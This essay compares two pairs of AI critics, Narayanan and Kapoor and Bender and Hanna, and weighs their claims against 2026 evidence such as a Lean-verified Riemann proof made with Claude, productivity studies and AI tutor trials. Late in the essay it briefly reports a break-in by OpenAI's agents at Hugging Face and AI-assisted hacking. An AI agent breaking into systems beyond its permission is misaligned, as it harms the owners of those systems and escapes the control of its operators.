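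Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about AI's power in 2026. In a July keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." He said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that makes them better. He takes that possibility seriously but does not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

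In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit research group to study what slows AI's effects on society and how institutions should adapt. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and organizations as fixed and demand that technology adapt to them. They write that slowing change can gain time but that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks progress. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

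### Three meanings of "works"

Saying that a system works can mean that it performs its task, meets its seller's claims, or does more good than harm. Machine translation can work in one sense but not another. Bender and Hanna grant that it can do well on newspapers written in the standard form of a few dominant languages, but it can fail drastically on an asylum claim in a minority dialect. If a company sold such a program as a replacement for asylum interpreters, the program could translate newspapers well without meeting the company's claim. Whether it did more good than harm would depend on how often officials used it for each purpose.

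Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue about performance. Although "as advertised" in their definition refers to the seller's claims, they argue that predictive AI can't do the job and that generative AI can. They are hopeful but not certain that generative AI will do more good than harm in the long run.

Bender and Hanna's critique depends more on what sellers claim about AI and on the balance of harm. Bender told the podcast All Tomorrows that the title of *The AI Con* means "it's all fake", but her explanation was narrower. She said that the claims are fake, the harms are real, and the con is the idea that AI can replace thoughtful human work. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a guide to the critics by a self-described AI skeptic, similarly describes her group as people who consider AI powerful and dangerous, not fake.

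Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that chatbots can perform many tasks is compatible with Bender and Hanna's claim that the companies making them are running a con. The two pairs disagree only about whether the benefits outweigh the harm and about Bender's further view that a chatbot's correct answers are due to chance.

### Harm from failure and harm from success

Narayanan suggests asking whether a product works as claimed and whether it could cause harm even if it does. The answers show which harms better technology would prevent.

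| Harm | Did the system work? | What would a better system do? |
|---|---|---|
| Police wrongly arrest Robert Williams | No, the match was false | Make false matches rarer, and surveillance easier |
| Police arrest a man over a mistranslated "good morning" | No | Prevent the arrest |
| Students use "undressing" apps on classmates | Yes, for the user | Make the fakes more convincing |
| A state tracks people with accurate facial recognition | Yes | Track more of them |
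| Attackers break into computers with AI agents | Yes, for the attacker | Help the attacker, unless defenders gain more |

Facial recognition appears twice because it can cause both kinds of harm. Narayanan says that mass surveillance with it "now works really, really well", and that this is part of why it is harmful. Accurate software can also lead to wrongful arrests. The police search that led to Williams covered 49 million photos. If the software wrongly matched one photo in a million, a search of that size would still produce about 49 false matches. A match can therefore be poor grounds for an arrest even if the software does well on tests that compare pairs of photos.

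The cyberattacks are the most recent case. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that the attacks weren't novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. The harm came from attackers getting what they wanted from AI, not from people trusting a chatbot too much.

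*The AI Con* opens with several harms of this kind. After the false arrests, Bender and Hanna turn to the undressing apps and then to "The Gospel", a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza in 2023 to choose targets much faster. A former officer said it facilitated a "mass assassination factory". Bender and Hanna write that it served to expand the target list and to justify doing so. They don't argue that it disappointed its users. Their earlier Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, also lists wrongful arrests alongside surveillance and deepfake pornography.

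Bender and Hanna use these examples against talk of human extinction because the examples are good evidence that AI does harm now. The examples do little to support the claim that AI is a con, though. A reader who concluded from the book that AI mostly doesn't work would be badly prepared for a surveillance system that works.

### Where the two pairs part

No public comment by either pair on the other has come to light, so this comparison rests on their separate statements. They agree on a good deal, including that companies, researchers and journalists are to blame for hype. Both pairs also distrust test scores for the same reason. Narayanan told VentureBeat, while the book was still in draft, that a score means virtually nothing unless the test matches the conditions in which people will use the system. Bender, in GeekWire, asks whether an evaluation "truly" models the task someone wants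 to automate.

Both pairs also doubt that AI is about to destroy humanity, though their views on this have diverged. In 2023 Narayanan called the argument for urgent action a "tower of fallacies", partly because he thought that making models larger had basically stopped improving them. By November 2026 he and Kapoor expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They have also dropped the view, which Bender and Hanna still hold, that worrying about catastrophe distracts from present harm. Their reason is that fear of catastrophe got politicians interested in AI, and that civil rights then received more attention too.

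Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most plainly with Bender and Hanna about whether it is ethical to use a chatbot. Both pairs are concerned about labor. According to The New Republic, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the exploitation of the workers behind AI its greatest tangible risk, and they report that data-labeling firms recruit prisoners and people in refugee camps. Some of their critics conclude that the only ethical choice is to avoid generative AI. Narayanan told VentureBeat that he respects this position but that "individual abstinence is not a solution to exploitative practices". He wants governments to make companies change their policies.

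He is right that one person's canceled subscription won't raise a data worker's pay. But his argument doesn't address people who abstain because they don't want to take part in something they think is wrong, whatever the effect. It also doesn't address collective refusal, which is what Bender and Hanna mainly recommend. An essay from the National Education Policy Center describes the aim as "making 'no' a viable option" rather than a full ban. Narayanan and Kapoor favor something similar for predictive AI and urge people to organize against it at work. They are less consistent about job applicants, who, they write, can "simply choose not to apply" where AI judges résumés. That is individual abstinence, and it can mean giving up many job opportunities. Narayanan points out that many employers use the same vendor, so one program can reject a person again and again.

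The New Republic ridicules that line. Its larger objection is that, in sorting AI by whether it works, Narayanan and Kapoor neglect who controls it and for what purpose. Their history of the field barely mentions the military, although the US Navy paid for an early neural network machine, the Mark I Perceptron, and the CIA used it from 1960 to 1964 to identify targets. Bender and Hanna, by contrast, put Cold War funding at the center of their own short history. Watters also makes the point about power and adds that AI remains a societal problem whether or not it works.

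Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation for why institutions buy bad software. Narayanan told Hendrix (2024) in *AI Snake Oil*, an interview for Tech Policy Press, that "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions". A personnel department with a thousand applications gets a list of ten names and an excuse for choosing them, even if the software picked at random. The New Republic replies that police forces and border agencies aren't broken in this sense. It argues that they want surveillance and control and may buy the software whether or not it predicts anything, so better information won't change their minds.

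This is a strong objection to the two questions as a complete guide, because neither covers who gets to decide. It is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who object, in a passage of their book that Quill quotes, to letting the people who now run AI decide its future. Kapoor also told Princeton Engineering that he worries about the companies' lobbying and their hold over research. These remarks don't answer the review directly, and they are less substantial than its history of military funding. The Allstate case in their book is more helpful. Maryland refused to let Allstate use its pricing software, which it judged discriminatory, but the company uses it in at least ten other states. Older customers in Maryland were protected because the state had, and used, the power to reject the software, and knowing how well it predicts wouldn't have protected them.

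## Does the critique hold now that AI systems can do more?

In chapter 6 of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna explain why they reject alignment research. They write that what companies are developing as AI "does not work" for the great majority of people alive today and doesn't help them either, especially in the Majority World, the mostly poorer countries where most people live. In context, "work for" is close to "benefit". A farmer without an internet connection gets nothing from a chatbot, however good it is. Adelstein replies in a review that about 15 percent of the world uses AI, but that leaves 85 percent who don't. On this reading, building a more capable model can't refute the claim. But the claim is also a poor reason to dismiss the danger from AI, since a system can harm people it has never helped.

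Bender's remark that a model's correct output is correct "just by chance" is harder to defend. She made it in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she also dismissed retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, because "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". She may have meant only that predicting likely text is not the same as aiming at truth, which is fair. But she compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, whose answers, unlike a model's, have no connection to the question.

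Adelstein complains that the book describes AI as if it hadn't improved since 2020, and notes that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology. Someone who never uses a chatbot can still study wrongful arrests or the pay of data workers, but will find it hard to keep track of what chatbots can't do. Adelstein gives little evidence for the many abilities he lists, which include inventing proofs and automating large parts of coding, but much better evidence has since appeared.

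### A proof that persuades a machine

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. In an ironically titled post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains it simply as the claim that the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what it would be if each integer *x* were prime with probability 1/ln(*x*), with an error that never grows much faster than √*n*.

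The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Bender argues that synthetic text seems to make sense because its readers supply the sense, as the islander did for the octopus. The proof is an unusually hard test of this argument because the kernel can't supply sense that is missing from the text. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, and a single invalid step makes the kernel reject the proof.

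The kernel could have a flaw of its own, and Aaronson warned that bugs in Lean had in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it, and two of those come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms alone. (He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.)

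People still have to supply meaning at one step. A checker can confirm that the code proves a certain statement, but a person has to read the statement and decide that it is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly two dozen lines that a person needs to read. The central line states that wherever the zeta function equals zero, the real part of the input is ½, apart from the known zeros at negative even numbers and the special point 1. The mathematician David Loeffler left out the exception for 1 when he first announced a formal version, and two colleagues noticed. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign a value there. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been trivially false. It is about −0.977, so the slip was harmless. Mathematicians had settled the wording before Claude proved anything, and Claude's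 proof had to match it.

Luck can't explain the result. Even with a checker to reject wrong guesses, random guessing would produce far too many of them to ever reach a long proof. The proof also contradicts a claim Bender made in a public debate in March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that feeding text to a model and getting text back only tests how closely it models its training data. But no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to model. Her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, foresaw breakthroughs in mathematics but wrongly expected that nobody would accept them until humans fully understood them.

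Anthropic also didn't pick an easy target after the fact. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, as saying that people had named this problem in advance for decades as a sign of dangerously capable AI. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. But one success doesn't show how many other problems Claude failed to solve.

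Aaronson observed that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed retracting, but none with one had so far. The uncertified papers presumably read well, so the episode supports Bender's warning that fluency does not guarantee truth. It still contradicts her claim that AI output is true only by accident.

Some AI skeptics handled the news badly. In *The Strange, Dark Tale*, Singal (2026) describes how accounts with large followings, and the well-known skeptic Gary Marcus, spread a physics student's mistaken claim to have found a fatal flaw in the proof. A better complaint is that almost nobody can read the proof, when mathematicians want a proof to teach them why something is true. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that it would fill some 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said more than 250,000, then admitted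 that this was a joke and that he had made the proof long on purpose. Five days after the original, a colleague of his at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, which should help.

Few jobs have anything like a Lean kernel to catch mistakes. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something closer to ordinary research in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research and had it design experiments and draw conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared its work with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. Eight problems in the field that AI companies know best is a narrow sample, but choosing a good experiment takes more than the random answers of a Magic 8 Ball.

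### Small savings at work, mixed results in school

The evidence on benefits supports Bender and Hanna better. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, covering 11 occupations and drawing on surveys from late 2023 and 2024. People who used AI saved on average 3 percent of their time, and only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain reached their pay. Three percent is a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, so Futurism overstated the finding when it concluded, in an article linked from the notes to Bender and Hanna's June 2025 interview on the radio program Techtonic, that AI wasn't exactly making workers more productive. But the saving is far less than advertised, and it gives some support to Bender's reply on KQED, "Where is everybody going?", to people who ask whether students who avoid AI will be left behind.

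METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got a worse result in a randomized trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. This is a reason to be careful with any figure based on workers' own estimates, including the Danish one. In early 2026 METR reported that newer data pointed to a speedup, but it didn't trust the size of the effect, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, even for an experiment.

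In December 2025 Hanna and Bender published a Japanese-language article in WIRED whose title predicted that productivity gains from AI would turn out to be an illusion. They were an illusion for the programmers in METR's first trial. But the prediction is much less safe for 2026, because that trial and the Danish surveys measured tools that are now long out of date.

Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) describes Google DeepMind's trial of its Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons. After eight weeks, math scores had risen by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The company estimates that this equals more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most.

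Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away* (August 2026), studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning program. The program produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. The third trial, which Liu and colleagues report in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), involved 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

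The best result comes from one of the countries that Bender and Hanna say AI doesn't work for. It is a single trial, reported by the company that makes the product, and teachers ran the lessons. Still, unlike the Riemann proof, it is direct evidence against the sentence in chapter 6.

A very capable system can easily produce small benefits. If a task takes up a share *p* of someone's week and AI makes it *k* times faster, the share of the week saved is *p*(1 − 1/*k*). For a task that takes 5 percent of the week, a tenfold speedup saves 4.5 percent of the week, and even an instant answer would save only 5 percent. The worker may then spend some of the saved time checking the output. Checking a proof is quick with the proof assistant Lean, but checking a legal brief means looking up every case.

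In schools, an exercise is useful only as practice for the student, whereas an employer wants the finished report. A better tutor can therefore do harm if students let it do the exercise for them. This may explain the fall in grades at the university, although the fall alone doesn't establish the cause. In Tennessee, the more basic problem was that students didn't open the tutor.

### A description, not a prediction

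In a Medium post in May 2026, Bender responded to the charge that new models have refuted her. She argued that "stochastic parrot" is a description of language models, not a hypothesis about them, so no new model can disprove it. She also pointed out that the products people use contain more than a language model.

The first point is correct but limited. A chess program that beats the world champion still works by searching through moves, and its victory doesn't refute that description. If "stochastic parrot" means only that a model produces text according to probabilities learned from other text, the Riemann proof doesn't refute it either.

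But a description this safe doesn't show what a model will get wrong. Bender has often used it to predict that right answers will be luck, that the octopus will eventually be found out, and that supplying good documents won't help. These predictions can turn out to be false, and the first has. The 2021 definition also includes the phrase "without any reference to meaning", which goes beyond describing a procedure. The phrase depends on Bender's account of meaning as a link between words and a speaker's intent, so people who define meaning differently can reject it without misunderstanding how the software works.

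Her point about the other parts is useful for the same reason as naming the task. Alpöge had Claude, a proof checker and his own judgment, so "a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis" is too simple. But as a defense of *The AI Con*, the point works against the book, because the book is about products, and companies sell all the parts together. If a search tool or a proof checker makes a chatbot reliable at some task, the product is reliable at it, however much credit the language model deserves.

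### Critics who never needed AI to be useless

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, defended the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a March 2026 article, despite its title, *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*. People associate fluent language with intelligence and infer that a fluent model must be intelligent, which she calls "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". More capable models don't refute this point, because the inference from fluency would be bad even if a model were intelligent.

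*Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) extends the "stochastic parrot" metaphor to agents, in which several copies of a model direct and check one another. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher at Cambridge, accepts that these systems write working code. But he argues that serious criticism of AI never depended on it being useless, and that useful agents lead to shoddy software, compounding failures and more waste, with nobody clearly accountable when something breaks.

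Bender did not take this as the defense Salvaggio intended. In *On Flocks*, a post on his site Cybernetic Forests, he recounts their exchange on the social network Bluesky. He had written that he was "kind of done with the stochastic parrot framing", meaning for agents, because people stop listening when they hear it. Bender replied that hostility to the phrase had something to do with misogyny, which he granted, and asked him to consider the privilege of being able to walk away from it. A week later she criticized the article's opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing". She asked which systems he meant by "AI", how he was measuring the advance, whom he was arguing with, and what he thought the systems could do that she and her co-authors denied.

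The writer Dan Kagan-Kans had accused the left of missing out on AI by treating it as autocomplete. Salvaggio answered that the AI in question was language models, particularly those that write code, and that what had advanced was the user's experience. The systems produce text, code and images that sometimes give people what they asked for.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) doesn't deny that a model could write useful code. Bender in effect denied it in her lecture three years later, when she treated correct output as accidental, because nobody should rely on code that is right only by accident. Salvaggio blames "lazy critique" for the idea that critics think AI is useless. He has anonymous posters in mind, but some of it came from Bender, and he is defending a better version of her position than the one she sometimes states. He is also right that dismissing AI as useless is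 a poor tactic, because a programmer who finds Claude useful will stop listening to anyone who insists that it doesn't work, and so won't hear about the labor or the electricity either.

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue that hype does harm whether or not its claims are true, because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry, spreads AI across society and leaves the public without a say. They therefore think that teaching people to spot false claims is the wrong response, and they want opponents to undermine the credibility of those who spread hype and to organize against them. That advice fits Bender and Hanna's call for refusal but not their list of questions for buyers, which is a way of spotting false claims.

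The Association for Human Mathematics took the same approach in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It doubted that any mathematician could be certain of the proof, which the Lean community answered within hours. Its main objection, which a correct proof makes more serious, was that AI companies now control instruments of scientific power and that no human can take responsibility for such a proof.

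An argument about power still holds if AI systems improve, because it doesn't depend on whether the claims made for them are true. But "con" is an accusation of deceit, and it loses its force if the truth of those claims doesn't matter. A hospital choosing software also needs to know whether the software works, whatever its view of the industry.

The target of the critique is also in dispute. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) warn that protesting against "AI" as if it were a single agent reinforces the companies' hype, because the term does not refer to anything coherent. Bender had made much the same point when she urged Salvaggio to stop treating "AI" as a name worth reclaiming.

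### Bender and Hanna in the autumn of 2026

In September, Bender responded to a summer of dramatic AI announcements in an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review, which she wrote with Timnit Gebru rather than Hanna. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) discuss Anthropic's claims about the hacking skills of its Mythos model, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and mathematical breakthroughs that both companies announced. They ask whether these developments are transforming civilization or are marketing. They argue that experts who looked closely found that poor security had made the hacking possible and that the mathematics was less novel than the companies had suggested.

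Poor security doesn't show that the attacker was weak, since most capable attackers would also take an easy way in. Gebru and Bender have a stronger case against phrases such as "rogue model", which make the product sound superhuman and shift the blame onto it from the company that built and ran it. The company is responsible whether or not its agents were highly capable, and arguably more so if it knew they were. The complaint about novelty may have been fair to the summer's results, but it would not have applied to the Riemann proof two months later, which solved a problem that had been open for 167 years. Neither Bender nor Hanna appears to have commented publicly on that proof.

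One episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, was mostly about politics. Its closing segment covered a report that Google would turn off search for schools that reject AI, a former senator's new job lobbying for the data company Palantir, and the election results on data centers. When Bender spoke at Stevens Institute of Technology in April, the science writer John Horgan asked her what realistic hope there was of stopping or slowing AI, given the companies' wealth and their alliance with President Trump. Horgan (2026) reports in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* that she found hope in the number of communities and politicians opposing data centers. In November, voters in many of those communities rejected data centers, which they could do without believing that chatbots are useless.
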